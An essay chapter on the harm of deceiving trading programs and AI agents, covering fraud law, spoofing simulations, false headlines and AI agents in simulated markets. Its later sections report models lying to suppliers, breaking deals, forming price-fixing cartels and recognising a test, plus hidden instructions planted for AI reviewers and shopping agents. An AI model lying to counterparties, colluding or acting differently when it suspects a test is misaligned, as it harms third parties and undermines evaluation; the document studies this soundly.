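Whether reliance can ever be a harm in itself depends on what harm is. On one common philosophical account, an event harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. In the share example, the market maker lost $10 but would have earned $20 without the false order, so by this measure the order harmed it by $30. If the firm had earned $5 instead of $20, the order would have harmed it by $15, even though the firm made a profit.

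In *Harm to Others* (1984), the philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm as a setback to an interest. People have an interest in anything they have a stake in, such as their savings, health or reputation. For criminal law, he counted only setbacks that also wrong the person who suffers them.

The two accounts usually give the same answer about financial harm, but they can differ when a lie turns out well. Suppose a company lies to a fund's trading program about a new drug. The program buys the shares, which then double in price for an unrelated reason. The fund is richer than it would have been if the company had told the truth, so the comparison shows no harm. A follower of Feinberg could answer that the fund also had an interest in choosing its own risks, and that the lie set back that interest whatever the shares did later. Relying on a lie would then come close to being a harm in itself.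 But the interest is the fund's, and the lie affects it only because the program was spending the fund's money.

American law includes both ideas. A plaintiff who wants damages generally has to show that she is worse off, while a prosecutor can rely on a broader notion of injury.

### When a high price becomes a loss

The question in *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005) was when someone who overpays for a share becomes worse off. The investors had bought shares in Dura, a drug company, in 1997 and early 1998, and said it had falsely claimed progress on a device for delivering asthma medicine. In February 1998 Dura warned of low earnings, which it blamed on slow sales of another product, and the shares dropped sharply. Dura did not reveal until November that the US drug regulator had found the device not approvable. The price then fell 21%, from $12⅜ to $9¾ (Fox, 2005, *Understanding Dura*),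 but the investors' complaint did not mention that fall.

The investors claimed only that the falsehood had made them pay too much, and the Supreme Court unanimously held that this was not enough. Fox lists three conditions for a loss: the falsehood raises the price, the investor buys at the raised price, and she doesn't resell while the price is still raised.

Suppose a false report lifts a share from $10 to $12 until the truth comes out.

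| Trader | What happens | Effect of the false report |
|---|---|---|
| An existing shareholder | Sells at $12 to a trading program | Gains $2 |
| The program's owner | Buys at $12 and resells at $12 a second later | None |
| A saver | Buys at $12 from the program and still holds the share when it falls to $10 | Loses $2 |

The saver bears the whole loss, even though she may never have heard of the report and the program may have bought because of it. A firm whose program trades quickly can often resell at the inflated price before the truth comes out. In the example, the saver's $2 went to the original shareholder, so the three of them together are no poorer.

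Fox thinks the Court misidentified the injury. In his view, the injury is the overpayment itself, because in an efficient market everything else that might affect a share's future price is as likely to raise it as to lower it. A buyer who resells at the inflated price was injured when she bought and recouped the loss when she sold. For the program's owner, this distinction matters for only a second. It matters more for someone who holds the share for years, because the Court did not decide whether an investor can have a loss if the price has since risen above what she paid. Fox argues against a blanket rule that she can't, and the comparative account of harm supports him. If she paid $2 too much, she is still $2 poorer than she would have been, even after the price rises to $15.

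### Injury without a financial loss

In *Kousisis et al. v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a fraud conviction even though the victim, Pennsylvania's transport department, got satisfactory work for its money. Stamatios Kousisis managed projects for a painting company that won contracts to restore a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia. The department required bidders to give part of the work to a disadvantaged business, so he promised to buy about $6.4 million of supplies from one, but that business only passed invoices along for a small fee. The painting company made a gross profit of more than $20 million.

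Kousisis argued that he could not be guilty of wire fraud unless he had meant to leave the department poorer. Justice Barrett answered that the statute forbids obtaining money by false pretences and does not mention loss. Older American cases mostly pointed the same way. In 1840 Maine's highest court upheld the conviction of a seller who had falsely said his horse was "called the Charley", although he claimed the horse was worth at least as much as the colt and $5 he received for it. Barrett quoted a Montana case's statement that "'injury' and 'pecuniary loss' are not synonymous terms". Citing *Dura*, she distinguished private claims for deceit, which are meant to compensate plaintiffs for economic loss.

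The same lie to an AI agent could therefore be a crime even if the agent's principal had no claim for damages. Suppose a woman tells her agent to buy a locally made desk, and a seller falsely says that his was made locally. The agent pays $300 for a desk worth $300. She has lost no money, but she paid for something she would not have chosen. Historically, most American courts would have let a buyer like her cancel the sale and get her money back. Feinberg's account explains this well, because she had an interest in buying a local desk. But the Court treated the injury as handing over property because of a lie. If the agent had believed the seller but then found the desk sold out, she would not have suffered that injury.

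Justice Gorsuch agreed that the conviction should stand but thought the majority had gone too far. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) describes his example of a babysitter who lies about her criminal record, takes excellent care of the children and collects her pay. Gorsuch feared that the majority had made her a federal criminal. He would have asked whether the victim got what he bargained for. The majority replied that a lie must be material, which excludes trivial ones.

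This safeguard may work less well for agents. A lie that sways a human buyer usually concerns something she cares about, but an agent may have picked up preferences that its principal doesn't share. Suppose an agent shopping for a desk favours sellers who say they have been in business since 1987, and a seller invents the date. The lie changes where the buyer's money goes, even though she doesn't care about the date. A prosecutor could still argue that the seller knew the date would matter to the agent. But if she gets the desk she asked for, the case looks more like Gorsuch's babysitter example than like Kousisis, because the lie harms only her general interest in not having people manipulate her agent.

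### Losses among other traders

A spoofer's false order can also hurt people whose programs never responded to it, but real markets give little evidence of how much, because nobody can observe the same day without the order. A simulation can run the same day with and without it. In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) simulated a market with either 28 or 65 trading programs. Some ignored the order book and priced the security from their own estimates of its value. The others also learned from recent orders which prices were likely to be accepted. A spoofer then kept a false order to buy 200 units just below the best genuine bid.

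For each setting, the researchers ran 20,000 pairs of simulations, one with the spoofer and one without. Within a pair, the programs arrived at the same times and had the same reasons to trade, so any difference came from the false orders. The table gives the average change in each group's total gains from trade, in the model's units of money.

| | 28 programs | 65 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that learn from the order book | −184 | −238 |
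| Programs that ignore it | +19 | +40 |
| Both groups together | −165 | −198 |
| Greatest possible gains from trade | 18,389 | 43,526 |

The programs that ignored the order book gained, because some of them could sell at prices that the misled learners had pushed up, but this offset only a small part of the learners' losses. No trader gained the rest, which equaled about 0.9% of the possible gains in the smaller market and 0.5% in the larger one, presumably because units ended up with traders who valued them less. Where most programs were learners, the price rise tended to grow over time, because each learner's higher orders became evidence for the others.

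In a separate test, the spoofer bought one unit, faked demand and then sold the unit. Faking demand raised its average profit from 201.8 to 206.1 in the smaller market and from 46.3 to 50.5 in the larger one. A bolder spoofer would have traded more than one unit, so we can't directly compare its gain of about 4 with the other traders' loss of 165. Still, the results suggest that spoofing can cost other traders much more than the spoofer earns.

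When Wang and colleagues let the programs choose their strategies again with the spoofer present, fewer used the order book, but in most settings some still did. Total gains were usually lower than without spoofing, though the effect was unclear in the larger market when the programs had very poor information of their own. Even with spoofing, markets where some programs learned from the order book did better than markets where none did. So people who never read an order book benefit when others can learn from it, and spoofing reduces that benefit.

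Defences can also harm the traders they are meant to protect. Wang and colleagues tried hiding the best one or two price levels in the order book, which made spoofing less effective. Other traders gained on balance in markets where the security's value moved moderately, but where it moved a lot, they lost more from the missing information than they gained from the protection.

Other simulations found harm in the same direction. In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023), ten fast programs that read the order book traded alongside a thousand that didn't. Spoofing harmed the ten, and larger false orders harmed them more, up to a limit. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that spoofing was much less profitable, and harmed others less, in markets with plenty of genuine orders. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a paper on governing AI in finance, reviews this kind of research and concludes that spoofing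 by trading agents makes markets less efficient and more volatile. It also describes a program that discovered spoofing after researchers told it only to maximise profit, so this harm can occur even when no person intends to mislead anyone.

The sizes are much less certain. In Wang and colleagues' smaller market, the order book held an average of 12 units on each side, so the false order was about 17 times as large as all the genuine orders on its side. Vorley's false order made up about 59% of the visible order book. The simulated spoofer also kept its false order in the market for most of the session, whereas Coscia's lasted milliseconds. Both differences probably make the simulated harm larger than the harm from one real episode.

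Real losses can also spread in a way these simulations don't capture. Suppose spoofing costs the market makers in a share $3,000 a day, and investors trade 10 million of those shares a day. The market makers can recover the money by charging an extra 0.03 cents a share. Even investors who traded when there were no false orders then bear some of the loss, each paying too little to notice or sue over.

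### Two false headlines

False news can move a whole market at once. On April 23, 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted, "Breaking: Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured." On April 7, 2025, social media accounts, then a CNBC banner and a Reuters headline, wrongly reported that White House adviser Kevin Hassett had said President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in new tariffs. Hassett had avoided answering when an interviewer asked him about a pause. The figures below are approximate and come from press reports and index prices.

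| | Hacked account, 2013 | Tariff-pause report, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of the S&P 500 share index | Fell about 1% | Rose to 3.4% above the previous close, after being down 4.7% earlier that morning |
| Temporary change in market value | −$136 billion | +$2.4 trillion |
| Time to the peak effect | About 2 minutes | Under 10 minutes |
| Reversal | Within minutes | Mostly within half an hour, after the White House denied the report |

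Many commentators blamed the 2013 fall on programs that scan Twitter for alarming words. That is plausible, but two minutes is also long enough for a person to read twelve words and sell. Some programs that never processed the message probably sold only because the price was already falling, and others may have withdrawn their offers to buy. The 2025 report took longer to spread, and we know people helped, because journalists put it on television. It also reached investors who were desperate for news about tariffs, so its greater effect is not evidence that programs had become easier to fool. We can't tell from either episode what share of the price movement came from programs that acted on the false words.

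The market-value figures also greatly overstate the harm. An investor who did nothing on April 7, 2025 gained and lost a lot on paper but finished the morning roughly where she would have been anyway. The report affected people who traded while the price was wrong, and whenever one of them paid too much, the seller got a good price.

Suppose a saver put $10,000 into a fund tracking the index at its April 7 peak. Two days later Trump announced a real 90-day pause, and her investment rose to about $10,400. If she had bought at the April 7 closing price, she would have had about $10,780. She made a profit, but the false report probably harmed her by a few hundred dollars, which is the kind of case *Dura* left open. Unlike the 2013 hackers' deliberate deception, the 2025 report may have started as a misunderstanding, but she was harmed by the same amount either way.

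People also use prices to value loans, settle contracts and decide whether to raise money. A company's board rarely bases a decision on a price that lasted five minutes, so brief distortions used to do little damage of this kind, but a program can act on them immediately. Mango's software lent Eisenberg about $110 million against a price that collapsed minutes later, and much of the money belonged to depositors who had not traded with him.

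### Honest companies and software that counts words

Senders who tell the truth can lose as well. In the earlier example of the large bids, the retrained program ignored honest bids along with false ones. Honest companies face a similar problem if software scores their reports and their rivals learn to improve their own scores.

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, studied whether companies write differently for machines. They used the number of automated downloads of a company's filings to estimate how many machine readers it could expect. Automated downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a summary of an earlier version of the study.

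The main test compared company reports from before and after 2011, when the finance scholars Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial documents. Software soon used the list to score the tone of company reports. After 2011, companies with many machine readers cut back on words from this list but not on words from the Harvard dictionary, an older list that had been available for many years. Better news alone should have reduced their use of both. A company whose share of machine downloads was one standard deviation higher than another's used fewer words from the new list, by 0.1 percentage points of its total word count, or about 50 words in a 50,000-word report.

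This is good evidence that companies adapt to software, but it doesn't show that they deceive it. A company that writes "we closed the plant" instead of "the plant's closure" has removed a word that software may count as negative, without hiding anything. Cao, Jiang and colleagues also found that companies with more machine readers make their filings easier for software to process, which helps readers. They compare the change in tone to companies' long-standing practice of sounding favourable to human readers "without being explicitly dishonest". To show that companies misled the software, researchers would have to find that its forecasts were worse because of the missing words. They might find, for instance, that companies that avoided those words later did worse than their scores implied.

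Some of the results fit the innocent explanation less well. The effect was stronger in companies that needed outside finance and in those with less to fear from lawsuits. This suggests that managers expected a better score to bring in money, and perhaps that they thought a court might disapprove. If so, a company that kept writing "loss" would look worse than an equally unsuccessful rival that avoided the word, and might pay more to borrow.

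The 2023 version of the study also used Google's 2018 release of BERT, an early language model, as a second event, and found support for the same explanation. Newer models probably make synonyms less useful, since they can detect bad news without any word from a list. But they also give senders new ways to influence them. In July 2025 Nikkei reported that 17 research papers contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as to give only positive reviews. Such an instruction asserts nothing about the paper, so it may not be a lie, but it could still disadvantage honest authors if a reviewer relied on the software.

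### When the victim was exploiting others

The sandwich bots that the Peraire-Bueno brothers trapped made money by raising the prices other people paid. Suppose someone orders 1,000 tokens at about $1 each, and a bot buys ahead of him so that he pays $1.02 each, costing him $20. If somebody then tricks the bot's owner out of $20, the owner is $20 worse off and, on the comparative account, is harmed as much as the buyer was.

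It doesn't follow that the loss matters equally. If taking the money from the buyer was itself wrong, Feinberg's requirement of a wrong gives one reason to discount the loss. In *McCord v. People* (1871), New York's highest court overturned a swindler's conviction because his victim had handed over a watch and a ring to escape arrest by a man he took for an officer. The court thought the law should not protect people who part with property for an unlawful purpose. Later law has mostly rejected that approach, rightly, because it would let swindlers target people whom nobody would protect. The owners of the sandwich bots had a stronger case than McCord's victim because no platform rule forbade what they did.

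We can punish the fraud and still give less weight to the victim's loss when adding up the harm to everyone else. Ordinary buyers save money if sandwich bots stop trading because they keep falling into traps, but pay more if spoofers drive market makers away. Both kinds of program try to profit from other people's orders, so asking whether a program is predatory isn't enough. The learners in Wang and colleagues' simulation used other traders' orders for their own profit, and the market generally worked better because of them. It seems fairer to ask what a program does for the people it trades with, although its owner and its critics will often disagree.

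### Could deception harm the program itself?

Deception harms a program only if things can go well or badly for the program itself and the deception makes them go worse. A trading program with a three-cent rule almost certainly has no such stake in what happens to it, and any money it loses is its owner's.

Language models are a harder case. Some philosophers hold that only beings with feelings have interests, so a model would have to be conscious, and there is no agreed test for that. Others think that frustrating a desire can be enough. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue along these lines in *AI Wellbeing* that some agents built on language models may have beliefs and desires, and therefore wellbeing, without necessarily being conscious. A critic can reply that an agent looks for a quiet refrigerator only because someone told it to, and would look for a loud one just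 as diligently if asked. Human desires have causes too, but people don't usually switch to wanting the opposite because someone asks them to.

Even an AI system with interests of its own might have no stake in a refrigerator. A lie about its own future would be more likely to harm it. For example, someone might promise to keep it running if it cooperates while planning to shut it down. The case for harm would depend on evidence that the system had a lasting preference about being shut down, not just the ability to produce sentences expressing one.

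### Measuring the wider harm

Exchanges hold the best data on harm to people, because their records show which account placed each order. Wang and colleagues mention a study of the Korea Exchange that used such data. Once a court finds that certain orders were false, an economist could identify everyone who traded before the price recovered and check how long they held what they bought. She could then subtract the winners' gains from the losers' losses to separate money that changed hands from money that traders lost overall.

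Trades that never happened leave no record, so she would need to compare market conditions instead. She could track the gap between buying and selling prices, and the number of genuine orders, before, during and after the weeks when Coscia ran his programs, and do the same for similar contracts he didn't trade. If the gap widened only where and when he was active, multiplying the increase by the volume of trading would give a rough figure for what he cost everyone else. One trader's effect may be too small to detect in a busy market, but that result would also be informative.

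With false headlines, the missing information is which orders came from programs and what those programs had received. European rules already require trading venues to be able to identify orders that algorithms generate. Comparing the timing of those orders with the times when news services delivered the headline could separate programs that may have acted on the words from those that responded only after the price moved. Measuring the harm to honest senders would take a longer study. If true announcements moved prices less after a run of false ones, and no other change in the market explained it, the difference would show how much credibility honest companies had lost.

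## What AI agents tell each other and what developers require

In nearly all the cases so far, a person sent the false message and a machine acted on it. AI agents now write to sellers, suppliers and competitors themselves, so the sender may be a machine too. In simulated markets, some agents have lied to the other side without being told to, and their developers' published rules only partly cover such lies.

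### Agents that shop and negotiate

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in September 2026. Muse books, buys and negotiates for its user, according to *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026). Later that month, CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* reported that it was at the top of the App Store. OpenAI introduced a rival, Dots, in September too. It opened Dots to subscribers on a cheaper plan on December 2, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, an agent notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

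Both companies ask for the user's approval before a payment is made. According to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), Muse needs a separate approval for each purchase, even if the shopper has already connected the store and saved a card. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) describes a similar step in Wallet, the feature for buying things inside ChatGPT. This matters for fraud law because a shopper who approves a purchase after her agent has repeated the seller's lie can say that she relied on the lie herself, as in *Langridge v Levy*.

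By the time the shopper approves a purchase, though, her agent may have rejected several honest sellers because a dishonest one made a better claim, and she never sees the rejected offers. She also may not know what her agent told the seller to get the price down.

*Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that most consumers say they don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money, so the approval step may last for some time. *Meta's Muse AI* (Sunny K S) reports that Meta plans to connect Muse users with businesses and charge transaction fees, so Meta will earn more when agents complete more purchases.

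Agents also sell things, but not yet very successfully. Andon Labs, which tests how AI models run businesses, has let several models think up and run real businesses. Its *Make Me a Million-Bench* shows that, as of December 2026, one of these businesses, Same Day Funeral Programs, had made two sales and lost $503. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic had a version of its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, and employees talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

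### False claims planted in a marketplace

Real transactions between agents are hard to study because the companies involved hold the records, so researchers build simulated markets. In one of the largest, *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), AI agents for customers bought from AI agents for businesses. If a customer wanted a particular dish from a restaurant with live music, for example, her agent searched for restaurants, asked their agents questions, received offers and paid for one. A second version of the market used building contractors instead of restaurants.

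The researchers tested whether false claims worked by adding them to one business's description and counting how many payments it received, out of a possible three. They compared this with the count when the description was honest. This resembles the replay test, because only the falsehood changes. The false claims included awards the restaurant had never won, invented reviews, and warnings about food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Two other versions contained text that looked like an instruction to the customer's agent.

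Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although Gemini paid the dishonest restaurant an average of 1.6 times out of three when the description contained the more forceful of the two instructions. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often gave the dishonest business every payment when its description contained such instructions. The two small models also paid it more when it used fake awards and reviews.

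All of these models are at least a year old, so the results are weak evidence of how easily a seller could mislead Muse or Dots today. They also don't show how often agents lie of their own accord, because the researchers wrote the lies. A payment to the dishonest business did not harm the customer if she got the dishes and amenities she had asked for at a good price, even if the business's award was fake.

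Another result suggests that speed may sometimes matter more than lies. When agents received several offers, they chose the first 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. An honest business that answered a few seconds late would usually have lost the sale even if nobody had lied.

### Lies to suppliers

Andon Labs runs a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which models have more opportunity to lie. A model gets $500 and a vending machine in a simulated San Francisco and has a year to make money. It finds wholesalers, negotiates with them by email and sets its own prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it. The model is told to maximise profit and that only its bank balance at the end of the year will count. The published part of its instructions doesn't tell it to lie.

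In September 2026 the company tested three new models, running each six times. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three lied to suppliers. Most of the quoted lies concerned what somebody else charged:

| Model | The truth | What it told a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Its current supplier charged $1.35 for a soda | The supplier charged $1.00 |
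| Claude Opus 5.5 | It had bought from a distributor for about three weeks | It had bought from the distributor for months, at prices about 21% below the real ones |
| Grok 4.7 | Another wholesaler charged $2.55 | The wholesaler charged $2.45 |

Opus 5.5 arrived at the 21% by working out that it had paid about 1.2 times a benchmark price and deciding to ask the new supplier for 0.95 times the benchmark. Since 0.95 ÷ 1.2 is about 0.79, each price in its email was about 79% of the real one. Asking for those prices would have been ordinary bargaining, but Opus 5.5 lied by saying that the previous distributor had charged them.

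Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window (the text the model can draw on when it writes) or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up on purpose. This test is close to the guilty state of mind that fraud law requires. Reasoning that shows the model inventing a price is much better evidence of a lie than the true figure being in the context window, because a model can overlook a number among thousands of messages. The test could also miss lies, since a model may deceive someone without writing down that it is doing so.

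The supplier who heard about the $1.00 sodas matched that price, which saved 35 cents per soda for Opus 5.5. The lie probably worked, but the supplier might have offered $1.00 anyway to win a new customer. Andon Labs could test this by rerunning the supplier from that point with an email that asked for $1.00 without the lie.

The quoted emails show that these models will lie, but not how often. Measuring the rate would require checking every statement about prices that a model made in a run. Honesty also varies by model. Andon Labs had already tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which never lied and made the most money, an average of $15,515. GPT-6 Sol, the first OpenAI model that the company had seen lying to suppliers, made $14,428, and Opus 5.5 made $9,235. Lying was therefore not necessary for success, though the comparison can't show whether it raised or lowered a given model's earnings.

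TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) warns, about an earlier round, that a model's behaviour in a simulation doesn't prove it would behave the same way in a real business. The instruction to care only about the bank balance also gives a model more reason to lie than most employers would want. But a small business owner might well give an agent a similar instruction without thinking about the consequences.

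### Broken promises between rivals

In another version of the test, called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email each other. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed in a round in July 2026. According to a Ukrainian account of the round, *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), the models had human names but knew their rivals were AI models.

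All three were paying $1.50 for a drink. Sol proposed that none of them should sell below $2.15, and promised that they would all sell out at a profit. After the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14. Sales of Opus's water fell to nothing overnight. Opus sent Sol an angry email but wrote that it would not report Sol to the managers, because it considered this competition, not fraud. When Opus matched the lower price, Sol complained to the managers and asked them to punish Opus.

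Opus's email sounds like the fair-play view, but whether Sol deceived anyone depends on what it intended when it made the proposal. If it already meant to undercut the others, it misrepresented its intentions, as Vorley and Chanu did when they placed orders they meant to cancel. If it changed its mind after the others agreed, it broke a promise but did not lie. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) counts 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3. Those figures measure unreliability, and perhaps only some of the 14 agreements were deceptive from the start.

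The agreement itself was also harmful. Real companies that agreed on a minimum price would be breaking competition law in most countries, and their customers would pay more. Sol's betrayal brought the price down by a cent. Reliable honesty between sellers' agents is therefore not always good for everyone else, since it makes price-fixing easier. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in June 2026 tests, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. It also falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted less. The pattern had changed again by September, when Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, but still lied to suppliers.

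### Do models lie more readily to machines?

None of these experiments measured whether a model treats a machine differently from a person, and no published study seems to have measured this for lies in business negotiations. Bansal and colleagues used only AI agents and left markets that mix people and agents for later work. Andon Labs' models lied to suppliers who presented themselves as ordinary wholesalers, and broke agreements with rivals they knew to be AI. But quoting a price to a supplier and promising a price to a rival are different tasks, so a difference in the models' honesty between them would not tell us much about the effect of who was listening.

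A better experiment would keep the negotiation the same and change only the description of the other side. Researchers would tell the model in half of the runs that a person reads the supplier's emails, and in the other half that a program does. The supplier's replies would have to be identical in style, since otherwise the model might be reacting to the style instead of the description. If models lied in 20% of negotiations with people and 30% with programs, researchers would need about 300 negotiations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Andon Labs used six runs per model, which would be far too few unless each run contained many separate negotiations.

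Another difficulty with such an experiment is that the model may suspect that nobody is there at all. In November 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had recognised the vending simulation and recalled details from the paper about it. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on the test, the model suspected that its trading partners were fake and treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as test questions. A model that believes it is writing to a simulation may think that a false statement harms nobody. Describing the other side as a program might strengthen that suspicion, and a higher rate of lying would then partly reflect what the model thinks about tests. Researchers would have to read the model's reasoning for signs of the suspicion and compare runs with and without them.

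### Text meant only for AI readers

People also mislead agents without negotiating with them. Some now add text to documents, web pages and product descriptions that an AI system will read but human visitors are unlikely to see. The research papers with hidden messages for AI reviewers were one example. In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers reported that 31 companies had put hidden text behind buttons that offered to summarise a web page with an AI assistant. The text was meant to make the assistant remember the company as a trustworthy source.

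Such text may contain an instruction, a false claim or both. The more forceful version that Bansal and colleagues tested falsely told the customer's agent that rival restaurants were closed or under investigation. This is a lie by ordinary standards, except that no person was meant to read it. Someone who thinks that only people can be deceived could call it deception only once the agent's recommendation reached the customer. The companies that hid text behind buttons expected the resulting recommendations to reach customers, so their conduct would soon count as deception even on this view.

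Companies that write filings with scoring software in mind are engaged in a milder form of the same practice, but people can read those filings. A person who saw a false claim that a restaurant had closed could call the restaurant to check, but hiding the text from human readers prevents this.

### Whom Anthropic's rules protect

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a long document about how their models should behave. Both companies revise these documents, and the versions described here are Anthropic's from January 2026 and OpenAI's from December 2025.

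Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets the broader standard that Claude should "basically never lie or actively deceive anyone it interacts with". This rules out white lies and false impressions that Claude deliberately creates with true statements. Claude may withhold information, so when it negotiates for a user, it doesn't have to reveal the most the user would pay. Anthropic describes the rule as close to an absolute prohibition, but not one.

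Under its constitution, Claude follows the instructions of its principals, which are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users. Some of these may be AI agents. If Claude negotiates for a user, the other side is not a principal, and Claude should be honest and considerate towards it without representing its interests, but this example comes in a sentence about people. The guidance on AI agents that are not principals is that Claude should be courteous to them if they are courteous, need not follow their instructions, and may be suspicious of those that act in bad faith. Under a more general passage, Claude should keep the same core values with AI systems as with people in the same roles, while staying sensitive to relevant differences.

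The most natural reading is that Claude should not lie to a seller's agent. The word "anyone" is broad, being allowed to be suspicious does not make lying acceptable, and the constitution's professional standards include not deceiving third parties for a principal. On that reading, Opus 5.5 broke its developer's rules when it invented its supplier's prices. Suspecting that a supplier is fake would not excuse this, because under the constitution Claude should also behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

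Still, the constitution doesn't say which differences between people and AI systems are relevant. Perhaps an agent's feelings matter less than a person's, which would justify bluntness but not lying. The constitution also forbids Claude from denying that it is an AI to someone who sincerely asks, but doesn't say whether a program can ask sincerely.

The honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, not to statements that both sides understand are not Claude's own views, such as lines in a role-play. A defender of Carr could argue that quotes from rival suppliers are also exempt because everyone in business expects some bluffing. This seems wrong for the $1.00 soda, because the lie could only lower the price if the supplier took it at least partly seriously.

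The constitution is less clear about lies that come from the user. Suppose a user tells Claude to write to a seller in his name and say he has another offer, when Claude knows he doesn't. The constitution's honesty rules cover what Claude itself asserts and leave requests for help with deception to its rules about harm. A letter that Claude drafts for the user to send probably counts as the user's assertion. An email that Claude sends while negotiating alone seems more like Claude's own, even if it is signed with the user's name. The standard about third parties would count against sending the email either way, but the document doesn't discuss this case.

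A separate passage, on messages between agents that work together, suggests asking whether the human principals would approve of a message if they fully understood it. This is a good test for agents that might conspire against the people they work for. But it gives little protection to the other side of a negotiation, because a user who wants cheap sodas might approve of an invented quote.

### Whom OpenAI's rules protect

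OpenAI's Model Spec has a narrower honesty rule. Under "Do not lie", it says that by default the assistant "should not mislead the user", either by making false statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. The rule covers the assistant's own honesty with the user, and other rules cover helping someone influence other people. A user or developer can set the default aside, for example to play a game that involves bluffing.

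A seller, whether a person or a program, is not the user. If a Dot falsely told an internet provider that a rival had offered a lower price, but told its user the truth about this, it would not break the rule as written. Other parts of the Model Spec might still forbid the lie, especially those against helping with illegal acts, because inventing a quote can amount to fraud. But they include no general requirement that the assistant be honest with the people and agents it deals with for its user.

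The Model Spec gives more guidance on what an agent should believe. By default, text in web pages, attachments and tool outputs has no authority over the assistant, even if it is phrased as an instruction. A message from another company's agent would normally arrive in one of these forms. The rule helps against hidden instructions but does little against false answers to the assistant's questions, because the assistant can't shop without relying on some of what sellers tell it.

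The models' behavior in the vending simulation didn't match the difference between the two documents. OpenAI's honesty rule protects only users, and GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers, but GPT-6 Astra never did. Opus 5.5 lied to them despite Anthropic's broader rule. A written standard describes what a developer is aiming for, but someone still has to test whether the training achieved it.

### What system cards report

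Developers publish some of their own tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. These tests often measure honesty towards users. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI compared the model's reasoning with what it told users and found signs of deception in 2.1% of answers, down from 4.8% for an earlier model. A comparable figure for statements to other companies' agents would be very useful to anyone writing a rule for such statements.

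Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes a test with several agents in which Anthropic told the model to pursue a narrow goal single-mindedly. The model was more willing to manipulate or deceive the other participants than earlier models from Anthropic and other developers. The test doesn't show how the model would act if its instructions also asked it to be honest, which a business could easily add.

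Anthropic's later card for Claude Opus 4.8 suggests that developers also need to test agents as targets of deception. Andon Labs found that the model had largely given up the deceptive negotiating of earlier Claude models but did worse than Opus 4.7 on the vending test, which the card partly attributed to weak resistance to adversarial agents. An agent that tells the truth and believes what it hears is easy to exploit. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that developers don't have to let agents lie again to fix this, because a model can do well against dishonest suppliers without lying to them.

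## Writing honesty rules for messages between AI systems

A developer that wants its agents to negotiate honestly has to decide which honesty rules apply when the other party is a program. An agent can state a false price limit, place an order it plans to cancel, or enter a made-up number in a required field. The five views about misleading machines suggest different rules for such messages, some much easier to enforce than others.

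### Five candidate rules

| Name | What an AI system must do | The view behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Human-reader rule | Never mislead a person who reads its message | A sender can deceive only people |
| Principal rule | Never mislead the person or firm for whom the receiving program acts | A lie to a program deceives its owner |
| Shared-channel rule | Never put a misleading signal where many others rely on it | A false signal deceives the whole market |
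| No-lies rule | Never assert what it believes to be false, whoever or whatever reads it | A lie can deceive the program itself |
| Bluffing rule | Follow the no-lies rule, except where the accepted rules of the setting permit bluffing | Outwitting a program is fair play |

The views don't strictly require these rules. Someone who thinks a sender can deceive only people might still prefer the no-lies rule, because an agent often can't tell who will read its message. Someone who thinks a sender can deceive programs might want a stricter rule, since true statements can mislead too. The no-lies rule covers only assertions because comparing a statement with the facts is easier than judging what impression it left.

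We can compare the rules by applying them to five messages. In each case the sender is an AI system and the first reader is a program.

1. Price limit: A shopper lets her agent spend up to $800 on a refrigerator. The agent tells the seller's agent that it can't go above $700.
2. False order: A trading agent enters an order to buy 20,000 shares that it intends to cancel.
3. Hidden text: An agent that writes product pages adds a line that only software will read, saying that owners call a noisy refrigerator quiet.
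4. Placeholder: A moving company's online form asks how many flights of stairs there are. The customer's agent doesn't know, but the form won't accept a blank, so it enters 0.
5. Test: An automated tester tells an AI shopkeeper that its main supplier has gone bankrupt, to see how it treats its customers. The supplier doesn't exist.

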